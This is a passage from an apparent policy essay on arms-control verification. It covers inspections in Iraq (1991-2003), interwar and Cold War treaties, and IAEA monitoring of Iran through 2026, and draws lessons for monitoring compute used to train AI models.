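Monitoring might also do harm by exposing violations. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson describe two ways in which publicising violations can weaken an agreement, contrary to the usual view that it strengthens one. A state that learns that many others are cheating may expect less disgrace if it cheats too, and one that learns of a neighbour's secret weapons programme may start its own in self-defence.

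In their model, a well-informed enforcer discovers that one state has broken the rules and decides whether to tell another. It publicises the violation if this would make the violator comply again, or if the other state would comply anyway. It hides the violation if the violator will not stop and the news would lead the other state to cheat too. Their archival research suggests that the United States acted this way. They find that it concealed what it knew about five nuclear programmes, including Israel's and Iraq's before 1990. Henry Kissinger, then the US national security adviser, argued in 1969 that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself".

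North Korea gives little support to the fear that publicizing violations leads other states to cheat. Carnegie and Carson count it among the cases in which Washington expected pressure to work, so their model predicts the publicity that followed. The pressure worked only for a time, yet neither Japan nor South Korea responded by building nuclear weapons, perhaps because both had American protection. In Iraq, the full exposure came after a military defeat, when the Security Council could impose disarmament, and other governments reacted by strengthening the rules. Neither case disproves the argument, since neither clearly combined a violator that would not stop with a neighbour that was close to cheating.

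Baute thinks that inspectors in Iraq before 1990 would have known more about the country's intentions if they could have combined open sources with information from other states. If the United States was withholding what it knew, as Carnegie and Carson conclude, that secrecy may be part of why the inspectors reported no violations.

Concealment also makes a monitor's silence less reassuring, as the two acknowledge. Suppose a state thinks there is a 20% chance that its neighbour is cheating. If the monitor reports every violation, its silence lowers that chance to zero. If it hides every violation it cannot reverse, and half of all violations are irreversible, its silence lowers the chance only to about 11%. A nervous state might consider that high enough to justify a programme of its own, even when nobody has cheated.

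A compute inspectorate would face this choice whenever it found a forbidden training run only after the run had finished. Its members can't undo the training, and a rival that hears about the new model may start a run of its own. Publicity is much safer if the inspectorate finds the run while it is under way, because the cheat can still stop.

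## Weapons inspections in Iraq from 1991 to 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq had much wider powers than the IAEA had used there before the war. Iraq secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991, but it also destroyed the records that could have proved this. Through the 1990s, it blocked some inspections. The United States invaded in 2003, largely to remove banned weapons that Iraq no longer had.

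Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that Iraq blocked the most intrusive visits to protect its government rather than to hide weapons. They use the case to test a general theory that monitoring close enough to prove compliance may also expose secrets an enemy can use.

### A floor and a ceiling for openness

Their model has two states, a monitor and an armer, in dispute over something they could divide between them. Each period runs as follows:

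1. The monitor either takes a costly action, such as war, sanctions or a matching arms build-up, or offers a division of whatever is in dispute. A costly action ends the game.
2. The armer decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.
3. If the armer accepts, it decides whether to invest secretly in new arms. An attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ.
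4. Success is immediately visible to both sides. If the attempt fails, the monitor detects it with probability τ, which is higher when the armer is open.

Without a deal, the armer stays closed and invests in arms, and the monitor either tolerates this or fights. Coe and Vaynman point out in an appendix that the armer stays closed because openness would make the armer easier to attack. It isn't trying to hide its arming, since both sides know about that anyway.

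In a deal, the armer gives up arming and the monitor makes more generous offers in return. The armer keeps to the deal if what it risks losing outweighs what it hopes to gain:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

S is the two sides' combined gain from having the deal rather than none, and is therefore the most the monitor can offer as a reward. G is how much better off the armer would be with new weapons than after getting caught and punished, and δ is the weight on the next period. The bracket on the left is the chance that an attempt is discovered, either because it succeeds or because it fails and the monitor notices.

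Suppose the things in dispute are worth 10 in total over time. Fighting a closed armer would leave the monitor with 7 and the armer with 1, so a deal saves S = 2. A newly armed armer would get 8, so G = 7. With δ = 0.9 and k = 0.1, the monitor must detect at least 22% of failed attempts if each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and at least 56% if the chance is 20%. This minimum is the transparency requirement, which plays the same role as the deterrence threshold in the basic game.

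If spies and satellites can meet the requirement, the armer can stay closed and the two sides can still make a deal. Otherwise it has to let in inspectors, who may learn about its defences as well as its weapons. That knowledge raises what the monitor could get by fighting. In the example, the deal collapses if this rises from 7 to more than about 8.4, because the total of 10 is then too small to keep both the monitor from attacking and the armer from expelling the inspectors and arming. The security requirement is that it stay within this limit. If attempts to arm succeed 20% of the time, the limit falls to about 7.7, so weapons that are quick to build make both requirements harder to meet.

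The first requirement sets the minimum level of openness for a deal, and the second sets the maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no level of openness supports a deal, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure the monitor would also endanger the armer.

Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether the armer was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The armer could open up until the monitor was almost certain to catch any cheating. Monitoring would never have to be perfect, because the armer does strictly better under the deal than without one.

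In this model, a state that is arming and opens up by less than the required minimum exposes its secrets without getting a deal. A government with a free choice would not do this, but a defeated one may have to.

The model allows for missed violations but not for false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say a modest false-alarm rate wouldn't change their results much, though a higher one would make deals harder to sustain. They also assume that each side understands the other's situation, including its reasons for secrecy, but the United States did not understand Iraq's reasons.

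### Twelve years of inspections

In April 1991 the Security Council banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to verify that the chemical, biological and missile programmes had ended, and left the nuclear programme to the IAEA. It also made relief from severe economic sanctions depend on Iraq's cooperation.

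Saddam Hussein recorded many of his meetings, and coalition forces captured the recordings in 2003. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that draws on them, he first ordered work on uranium enrichment to resume after the war, but changed his mind under the threat of renewed attack. He had the weapons destroyed and the evidence covered up, and declared only what he thought the UN already knew. He expected the inspections to be short. By August 1991 he was complaining to his advisers that he had given up everything and received "not even a piece of bread" in exchange.

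The cover-up went badly. That September, inspectors found documents about the nuclear programme, and Iraqi officials tried to stop them from leaving the site with the papers. Iraq tended to admit only what inspectors had evidence of, which American officials called "cheat and retreat". In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring of key facilities, hoping that this would end the sanctions, but they stayed in place.

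In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, a senior figure in the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and told inspectors what he knew. Iraq then moved boxes of weapons documents to Kamil's chicken farm and hinted that the inspectors should look there. A CIA review later concluded that major concealment ended that year. But the new disclosures convinced Western analysts that Iraq was very good at hiding things. Its effort to put biological agents into bombs and missile warheads, for example, had been larger than the UN had suspected.

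UNSCOM responded by investigating how Iraq had hidden its programmes, which meant visiting Saddam's palaces and the Special Security Organization. Coe and Vaynman think transparency and security conflicted severely at these sites. Saddam lived in the palaces, which were large enough to conceal weapons work, and the organization that had concealed the programmes also guarded him. The United States was covertly helping his opponents to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and it reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these.

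In March 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said that Washington did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. Saddam told his advisers more than once that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". In August 1998 he stopped cooperating with the inspectors. That October Congress passed a law making his removal American policy, and in December the inspectors left just before American and British air strikes.

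The inspectors returned in November 2002, when the United States was preparing to invade. Hans Blix, who led the UN team, described an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence and people to interview, but Iraq had little left to show after the destruction of 1991. The inspectors spent their time dismantling missiles that exceeded the permitted range by 30 kilometres. The invasion began in March 2003.

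The Iraq Survey Group, a team of mostly American weapons experts, could then go anywhere in the occupied country. In its interim report in October 2003, the group reported finding remnants of old programmes, including a secret network of laboratories with equipment suitable for chemical and biological research, but no weapons or evidence of ongoing programmes, according to the Acronym Institute. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. Suspicion of Saddam was still reasonable, because the group ultimately concluded in *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) that he wanted to end sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons afterwards.

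### Why Iraq blocked inspectors when it had nothing to hide

Fear for the government's survival explains Iraq's obstruction of inspections in the late 1990s well. In the captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would threaten internal security, and the sites they blocked fit that concern. This fear explains the obstruction up to 1995 less well, because Iraq was then hiding real evidence of past programmes.

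*Sanctions with Inspectors* puts more weight on the lack of reward for compliance. Iraqi leaders feared that each admission would bring more punishment, and after 1995 they increasingly believed that nothing they did would end the sanctions. If a country faces the same sanctions whether it complies or is caught cheating, the deterrence threshold rises to 1, and even perfect monitoring would leave the country indifferent between complying and cheating. Iraq nevertheless kept its programmes suspended, perhaps because it still hoped that France and Russia would get the sanctions lifted.

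The two explanations suggest different remedies. If Iraq mainly feared spies, it needed inspectors with no ties to an intelligence service, but if it had mainly lost hope of sanctions relief, it needed a believable promise that relief would come. Washington's policy of removing Saddam undermined both, so it is hard to tell from the record which would have mattered more.

After his capture, Saddam gave the FBI another reason, saying he had lied about his weapons to keep Iran guessing (National Security Archive, 2013). *Sanctions with Inspectors* reports no new support for this in the captured records, and Coe and Vaynman reject it. Saddam may well have preferred to remember his actions as a clever bluff. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2010), he assumed that the United States must already know he had no weapons. If so, he would have underestimated how much his refusals were hurting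 him.

### How obstruction came to look like guilt

American officials treated Iraq's refusals as evidence that it had something to hide, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that the regime might be protecting itself. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40% chance that Iraq has a secret programme. It expects a guilty Iraq to block inspectors 90% of the time and an innocent one 20% of the time. When Iraq blocks them, the government's estimate rises to 75%. But if an innocent Iraq that fears a coup would block them 80% of the time, the estimate should rise only to 43%.

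The absence of evidence didn't help Iraq either. According to Coe and Vaynman, US intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, and based this almost entirely on presumption. They thought Iraq was so skilled at concealment that they didn't expect to find direct evidence even if it was guilty, so they could learn nothing from a clean inspection. The CIA later explained its mistake, in Time's summary, by saying that Saddam used to lie about having such weapons, so it believed he was still lying.

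*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) explains how this kind of uncertainty can cause a war. If a rival's military investments are perfectly visible, the threat of a preventive attack deters any investment that would cause a large and rapid shift in power, and there is no war. If the investments may go undetected, the rival is tempted to arm in secret and complete the shift before its adversary can respond. The adversary knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that the rival is arming.

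Extending the earlier example shows when this happens. Suppose the government loses 2 if it fights a preventive war and 10 if it lets Iraq complete a secret programme. It attacks if it thinks the chance of a programme is above 20%. Without inspections its estimate is 40%, so it attacks. Now suppose inspectors would find 80% of programmes, Iraq blocks some of their visits, and they find nothing at the rest.

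| What the government believes about blocked visits | After Iraq blocks visits | After inspectors then find nothing | Does it attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An innocent Iraq would rarely block them (20%) | 75% | 38% | Yes |
| An innocent Iraq would usually block them (80%) | 43% | 13% | No |

The inspectors do the same work and find the same things in both rows. In the first row, they leave the government about as suspicious as it would have been without them. If they would have missed more than about 22% of programmes, the government ends up more suspicious than it would have been with no inspections. Partial inspection can therefore reassure a rival less than no inspection if the rival treats obstruction as stronger evidence of guilt than it is and the inspectors' access is too limited to correct the mistake. A government that correctly judged how often innocent states obstruct would not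 have this problem.

Debs and Monteiro doubt that inspections could ever have proved that Iraq was not pursuing weapons. Coe and Vaynman disagree. They argue that inspectors could in principle have watched every possible facility, and that the Iraq Survey Group did something similar at modest cost. But the group worked in Iraq after the government had fallen. Its work shows that enough access can establish whether a country is pursuing weapons, but not that a government in power could have survived granting that access, which is the difficulty Coe and Vaynman's own model describes.

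### Did partial inspection do worse than none?

The inspections certainly didn't leave Iraq better armed than it would have been without them. In the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq*, Daryl Kimball credited the inspectors with removing most of Iraq's prohibited capabilities even without its full cooperation. MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003) argued that inspections had worked if the aim was to contain Iraq's weapons capacity, citing the system of long-term monitoring and import controls. Under pressure from inspectors, Iraq let them destroy eight buildings where it had worked on nuclear weapons. Mahdi Obeidi, the scientist who ran Iraq's research on centrifuge enrichment, concluded by 1993 that the inspectors had rid the country of its machinery for making a bomb.

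Inspections were only part of the reason Iraq's enrichment work ended. Bombing had wrecked many facilities, and sanctions made them harder to replace. But Saddam ordered the work to restart after the bombing, so bombing alone probably would not have ended it.

Inspections were much less successful at reassuring the US government. Before the war, the Washington Institute, an American think tank, warned that imperfect inspections would create a false sense of security, as the IAEA's visits to Iraq had before 1990. American leaders instead made the opposite mistake and believed in weapons that did not exist. In another paper, the institute warned that if inspectors returned and found little, governments would lose the will to keep monitoring. That concern was better founded, since Saddam did intend to rebuild his weapons programs once the pressure eased.

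Little evidence suggests that the inspections increased American suspicion. US agencies reached the same general conclusion in 1997, when inspectors were in Iraq, as in 1999, when they were not. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) judged that before 2002 the agencies had a generally accurate picture of Iraq's nuclear and missile programmes but overestimated its chemical and biological weapons. It suggested that the agencies may have wrongly assumed that production would keep growing with or without inspections. If so, they overestimated the weapons partly because they underestimated the effect of inspections.

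Iraq had a better case than anyone else for calling partial inspection worse than none, because it exposed sensitive sites to a hostile power and remained under sanctions. Partial inspection was worse than none for everyone else only if it helped cause the 2003 war.

Several pieces of evidence suggest that the United States would have invaded regardless of what the inspectors found. In March 2002 President George W. Bush told a group of senators that "we're taking him out". That July his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, told the diplomat Richard Haass that the president had already made up his mind. A British government memo recorded that "intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". On the eve of the war, Bush said privately that American forces would go in even if Saddam left the country.

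Other evidence suggests that the Bush administration was more hesitant. In February 2002 Bush wondered aloud whether the threat of overthrow might make Saddam change. The historian Melvyn Leffler, whom *Sanctions with Inspectors* cites, found that the administration never decided whether its priority was to remove Saddam or his weapons.

If Bush had firmly decided on war by mid-2002, the quality of the inspections mattered much less than Coe and Vaynman suggest. They write that the war would have been avoided without the tension between transparency and security. In their model, conflict leaves both sides with less to share, so some deal is always better than conflict. But a government that wants to remove a rival for its own sake may not see any such deal. Stronger inspections might still have made the war harder to justify. MERIP noted that no other Security Council member had an official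 policy of regime change, so a convincing finding that Iraq had disarmed would have weakened the American case abroad.

Some American critics of the war argued at the time for accepting the remaining doubt. The Arms Control Association proposed resuming inspections and tightening controls on Iraq's borders. It acknowledged that this might give less certainty than an occupation, but it would avoid an occupation's drawbacks. Its analysts thought Saddam was probably rebuilding some programmes, so they considered the policy reasonable even if he was partly guilty.

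### Agreements that needed no inspectors

States can avoid this problem when they can check each other's weapons from a distance. Between the world wars, the Washington and London Naval Treaties limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so states could monitor each other through spies and newspaper reports. Britain's navy accepted that rivals could build slightly oversized ships undetected, but expected to notice any large excess. The limits held back naval competition until the mid-1930s.

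The same governments could not agree on limits for aircraft and armies. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, and countries with conscription could quickly call up trained men, so outside observers couldn't tell who was complying. Inspectors might have been able to tell, but Britain did not want them. Its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and it feared that France would stop relying on Britain's promise of protection if it saw "the bareness of the cupboard". AI chips are more like the aircraft factories than the battleships, because they also have civilian uses.

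Coe and Vaynman find a similar pattern in the Cold War.

| Weapons under negotiation | Could each side check from outside? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1920s and 1930s | Yes, through spies and the press | Treaties without inspections |
| Aircraft and armies, 1920s and 1930s | No | No agreement |
| Strategic nuclear weapons, 1964 | Not well enough | No agreement |
| Strategic missiles, SALT I (1972) | Yes, by satellite | Treaty without inspections |
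| Intermediate-range missiles, INF Treaty (1987) | No, the launchers moved around | Treaty with limited inspections |

The 1964 talks and the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) covered similar issues. Coe and Vaynman attribute their different results to better satellites, which let each side count the other's fixed missile silos without entering its territory. This partial monitoring revealed few extra secrets and was good enough to deter cheating.

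Satellites could not reliably track the mobile launchers covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized that they couldn't accept such inspections at their own sites either. The United States later proposed limiting the most intrusive inspections to a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations under this plan, but judged that the plan would catch enough of them.

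The INF case shows that partial monitoring is not always worse than full monitoring. The demand for nearly unlimited access had produced no treaty, while a narrower plan helped produce one that eliminated an entire class of missiles. Better inspection methods may not fully explain this success, because Soviet leaders had also changed their view of the risks. They had decided that their generals resisted inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength.

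Cases like these do not test the theory cleanly, because the main evidence that inspections threatened a state's security is often what its officials said while refusing them. Officials who oppose an agreement for other reasons can also claim that inspectors are spies. The naval treaties and SALT I are stronger evidence on this point, since ships in open yards and missiles in fixed silos were easier to count than aircraft reserves or mobile launchers, regardless of what negotiators said.

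## Nuclear monitoring in Iran from 2015 to 2026

In 2015 Iran accepted inspections far more intrusive than ordinary safeguards, and it later cut them back in stages. Monitoring of its nuclear programme went from very close to partial to almost none, so all three levels can be compared in one country. The comparison is imperfect because Israel and the United States twice went to war with Iran during this period.

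Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Fast-spinning cylinders called centrifuges raise that share. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 5% or less, while weapons usually need about 90%. The early stages take most of the work, so enriching uranium to 60% takes about 99% of the work needed to reach 90%.

### What inspectors could see under the 2015 deal

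In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. In exchange for sanctions relief, it limited enrichment to 3.67%, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog raises ‘proliferation’ fears over Iran sites*. It also limited its stock to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, which contains about 200 kg of uranium.

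Ordinary safeguards track nuclear material. The 2015 nuclear deal also let the IAEA track what Iran would need to make more of it, including uranium ore concentrate and the rotor tubes and bellows inside centrifuges. Instruments at the enrichment plants measured enrichment levels continuously, and Iran applied the Additional Protocol. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, writes in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025) that inspectors had long made hundreds of visits a year to Iran, using more than 1,000 person-days, and that the deal made the system even stricter.

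Following the supply chain gave inspectors several chances to notice a secret enrichment plant. Suppose such a plant had a 50% chance of escaping notice at each of three points: when Iran obtained the uranium, when it made the centrifuges, and when it ran the plant. If the three checks were independent, the plant would escape all of them 12.5% of the time. Without the first two checks, it would escape 50% of the time, even if inspectors kept visiting every declared site.

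The deal did not settle old suspicions. The IAEA had investigated Iran's covert nuclear work since 2002 but paused the inquiry from 2015 to 2018, according to *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025).

### How Iran withdrew access

President Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018. Iran kept to its commitments for another year, then began dropping them one by one. On 23 February 2021 it stopped applying the rest, including the Additional Protocol. It still let inspectors into its declared enrichment plants, but not into the workshops that made centrifuges. Some IAEA cameras went on recording in the workshops, but Iran kept the recordings.

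In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and other equipment installed under the deal. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concludes that, as a result, inspectors permanently lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, their main parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate.

The table combines the deal's limits with figures that the IAEA reported at each stage.

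| Date | Highest enrichment | Enriched uranium | What inspectors could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to early 2019 | 3.67% | About 200 kg allowed | Declared sites and the supply chain |
| February 2021 | 20% | About 3,000 kg | Declared sites |
| May 2022 | 60% | About 3,800 kg, including 43 kg at 60% | Declared sites, with cameras about to go |
| 13 June 2025 | 60% | 9,875 kg, including 441 kg at 60% | Declared sites, until the strikes |
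| December 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | One power station |

Iran's stock of enriched uranium grew to almost 50 times the 2015 deal's limit while inspectors were still visiting the enrichment plants. The inspectors measured the growth but had no power to stop it. Like Iraq in the 1990s, Iran also had little reason to expect that compliance would be rewarded, because the United States had restored sanctions while Iran was still keeping the deal.

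### Why a broken record cannot simply resume

Inspectors who return after a gap can count the material they find, but that count won't show what Iran made, used and lost in the meantime, which material accounting also requires them to know. Iran could give them its own records of those years, but they would need other evidence to check the records against.

Inspectors don't know how many centrifuges Iran made after February 2021. If it could have made up to 100 a month in secret, then by June 2025, 52 months later, it could have had anywhere from none to 5,200 that inspectors had never seen. This rate is only an illustration, but it isn't unreasonably high. Iran has said that a tunnel complex under construction near Natanz will hold a plant able to assemble several thousand centrifuges a year, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment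 of Iranian Nuclear Sites*.

The June 2025 strikes made uncertainty about hidden centrifuges matter more. Before them, Iran had over 20,000 centrifuges installed at its declared plants, so a hidden 1,000 would have added about 5%. The institute later estimated that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 (reported in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025)). If that is right, a hidden 1,000 could now be most of what Iran has left. They would also be enough for a small secret plant, because enriching uranium from 60% to 90% takes so little work.

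The uranium record was much better until the strikes. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the estimated 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, so less than 2% of the total was only estimated. Since the strikes, the amount Iran could still recover might be anything from zero to all 440.9 kg, or more if it has secretly enriched further.

Rauf thinks inspectors could partly rebuild this record. The IAEA still has an accurate count of tagged storage cylinders from just before the attack, and the uranium enriched to 60% would fit in 16 or more cylinders, each about a metre long. If the cylinders are intact, inspectors could check them against that count. But the strikes may have scattered some of the uranium as dust or mixed it with rubble. If inspectors recovered 90% of the stock, the missing 44 kg would contain about 26 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than the IAEA's significant quantity for a bomb. Iran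 could say the strikes had destroyed it, and inspectors might be unable to verify this.

A gap in compute monitoring would be harder to repair in one respect, because inspectors who returned to a data centre could recount the chips but not the calculations done in the meantime. Suppose a site has 20,000 chips, each capable of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. After 90 days without monitoring, the site could have done anywhere from zero to about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training, even if every chip were still there. Tamper-proof logs could narrow this range if they kept running while the inspectors were away.

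### The finding and the strikes of June 2025

While the newer gaps grew, the IAEA was still investigating the old suspicions. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors sampled three undeclared sites and found signs of nuclear material from work that Iran had abandoned in the early 2000s. They did not find Iran's explanations credible. In November 2024 the IAEA's governing board passed a resolution asking for a comprehensive report. Iran retaliated by announcing that it would quadruple its monthly production of uranium enriched to 60%.

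The report came out on 31 May 2025. Rauf notes that it found no credible sign of an ongoing, organized weapons programme, but the IAEA could not assure its members that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful. On 12 June the board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The board based this finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities.

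That same day, Iran told the IAEA that it intended to set up another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel attacked Iran that morning. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the fighting ended two days later.

In February 2021, Iran stopped applying modified Code 3.1, a rule that requires a state to give the IAEA design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. As a result, inspectors did not receive this early notice about the enrichment plant at Isfahan. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

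### From suspension to deadlock

The IAEA itself stopped inspections when the strikes began, for safety reasons and with Iran's agreement. On 2 July 2025, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation until its Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met.

Inspectors regained some access that autumn. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new procedures in Cairo on 9 September, but European governments restored UN sanctions later that month. Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November, after the IAEA's board passed another resolution criticizing Iran. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), by late February 2026 inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 declared facilities that were not attacked, but none of the nine that were. Satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels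 where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium, but could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

On 26 February the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, advised American and Iranian negotiators on verification. Technical talks were due the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records one visit after that, to the Bushehr nuclear power station at the start of June.

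The memorandum that ended the war in June 2026 called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026). Trump announced that Iran had accepted inspections "long into the future", but Tehran said it had decided nothing (Sim, *Trump touts Iran inspection deal as Tehran disputes terms*, 2026). IAEA chief Grossi insisted the inspections were "going to happen" (Euronews, *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'*, 2026).

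By November, no inspections had taken place at the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter. The IAEA aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, but by then it had not seen Iran's for about a year and a half.

Each side now wants the other to move first. Iran refuses to discuss monitoring while Trump threatens further attacks, according to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Grossi answered an earlier version of this argument by saying that Iran's legal duty to cooperate does not depend on the removal of threats. Rauf points out that Iran wants guarantees against attack, but that other governments could credibly give them only after the IAEA had accounted for Iran's nuclear material.

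Trump said on 12 November that the United States did not need a deal with Iran (Arms Control Association, *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*, 2026). He then threatened new strikes in 2027 if talks failed (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump threatens new Iran strikes in 2027 if nuclear talks fail*), and on 1 December he said the United States was no longer seeking a deal (CGTN, *Trump says US no longer seeking Iran agreement*, 2026).

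### Did inspection data help the attackers?

Iran has raised the concern that others could exploit what inspectors learn. In a letter that AP describes, it objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and asked the IAEA to make sure nobody "disclosed, misused or exploited" such information. The letter doesn't establish that inspection data guided the strikes of June 2025.

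The choice of targets doesn't establish that the attackers used information from inspections. The locations of the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow had been public for years. The attackers also hit centrifuge workshops in Tehran and Karaj that inspectors had been unable to monitor since February 2021, so they must have had older information or sources of their own. Inspectors did have some detailed knowledge of building layouts, which could still have been useful to the attackers.

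The fear could keep inspectors out even if it is unfounded. Before the strikes, an inspection of the 60% stock mostly confirmed what was at known sites. If Iran has since moved the surviving cylinders, an inspection would reveal their new location, which is what an attacker would most want to know. The strikes therefore worsened the transparency–security trade-off, because they made openness more dangerous for Iran while increasing everyone else's need for information.

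### Three explanations for the attack

Partial access may have fed suspicion and helped cause the attack of June 2025. After 2021, nobody could rule out that Iran had a hidden stock of centrifuges. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state may attack because of this kind of uncertainty, even without conclusive evidence. The board issued its finding one day before the first bombs fell, and Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, writes that the finding seemed to begin a serious escalation. Before the vote, the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* warned that censure could lead Iran to expand its nuclear work or reduce access, and that such a spiral could increase the risk of conflict.

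The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, since Israel must have started planning the operation before the vote. The vote might still have given it a convenient moment or diplomatic cover. The finding also concerned Iran's lack of cooperation over undeclared sites, rather than the cameras it removed in 2022. Inspectors could see and report the most alarming part of the programme, the 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. Fuller monitoring would have revealed the same stock, so it might have calmed fears about hidden centrifuges, but not about the uranium.

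A more favourable explanation is that partial access preserved useful knowledge and delayed the conflict. It clearly preserved knowledge, since inspectors were inside the enrichment plants until 11 June 2025 and could tell other governments almost exactly how much uranium Iran had there. The evidence of delay is thinner. Asharq Al-Awsat's *France Says IAEA Governors Must Help Send Strong Message to Iran* reports that Western governments dropped a planned resolution rebuking Iran in September 2021 after it agreed to prolong some monitoring, but this doesn't show that monitoring delayed the war.

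Iran's enrichment plants also went more than four years without an air strike after the 2021 cut, while the second war began eight months after Iran suspended cooperation. This timing is consistent with access restraining attackers, but also with the first war making a second one easier to start.

Politics explains the main turning points better than the amount of monitoring does. The United States left the deal when inspectors had their best access and Iran was complying. Iran cut access in response to that withdrawal and the sanctions that followed, and ended the Cairo agreement after a political defeat at the IAEA. The attack of February 2026 came two days after a round of negotiations in which Grossi discussed how to verify a settlement. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA similarly says that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reverses cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited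 IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). He leaves out the cuts Iran made in 2021 and 2022, before anyone bombed its enrichment plants.

Monitoring still mattered, partly because access became a bargaining chip. Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026) lists the inspectors' lack of access as one of the obstacles to a settlement. A state can bargain with access only if it can withdraw it, so monitoring that depends on continued consent gives the inspected state a threat to use. Each time Iran carried out that threat, it destroyed information that might later have helped it demonstrate its restraint.

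Little in this history suggests that partial monitoring was worse than none. Between 2021 and 2025, it gave governments a reliable figure for Iran's uranium, though not for its centrifuges. Now they have no reliable figure for either, and the risk of another attack remains. The stronger lesson is that withdrawing monitoring differs from never having had it. A country that has never admitted inspectors reveals nothing new by continuing to keep them out. But when Iran removed cameras that were already running, its rivals had to consider what it might want to hide, even though retaliation for sanctions was enough to explain the removal.

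American and Israeli records from before June 2025 would be the best evidence for deciding between the three explanations. If planners raised their estimates of hidden centrifuges after the cuts in monitoring in 2021 and 2022, and leaders attacked because of those estimates, that would support the view that the gaps helped bring on the attack. If leaders put off an earlier strike because they trusted inspectors to warn them in time, then partial access did delay an attack. If leaders had decided to attack regardless of what the inspectors reported, that would support the political explanation.

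A full inspection of Iran would show whether it used the gaps in monitoring to cheat. Former negotiators expect verifying its uranium to be a "heavy slog" (Furlong, in *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'*). If inspectors found the tagged cylinders intact and no sign of unreported centrifuges, the suspicion of cheating would have been mostly unfounded. If they found several thousand unreported centrifuges, Iran's rivals would have been right to worry about the workshops they could no longer see.

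## AI race models in which knowing more about a rival raises the risk

Until June 2025, inspectors could tell Iran's rivals almost exactly how much uranium it had enriched, although they could not show that its programme was peaceful. Compute monitors might similarly be able to count a rival's chips, which gives a rough idea of its strength, without being able to prove that it is keeping to a cap. In several models of AI races, this knowledge can make a race more dangerous, mainly when the rivals turn out to be close in strength.

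### A race in which safety slows a team down

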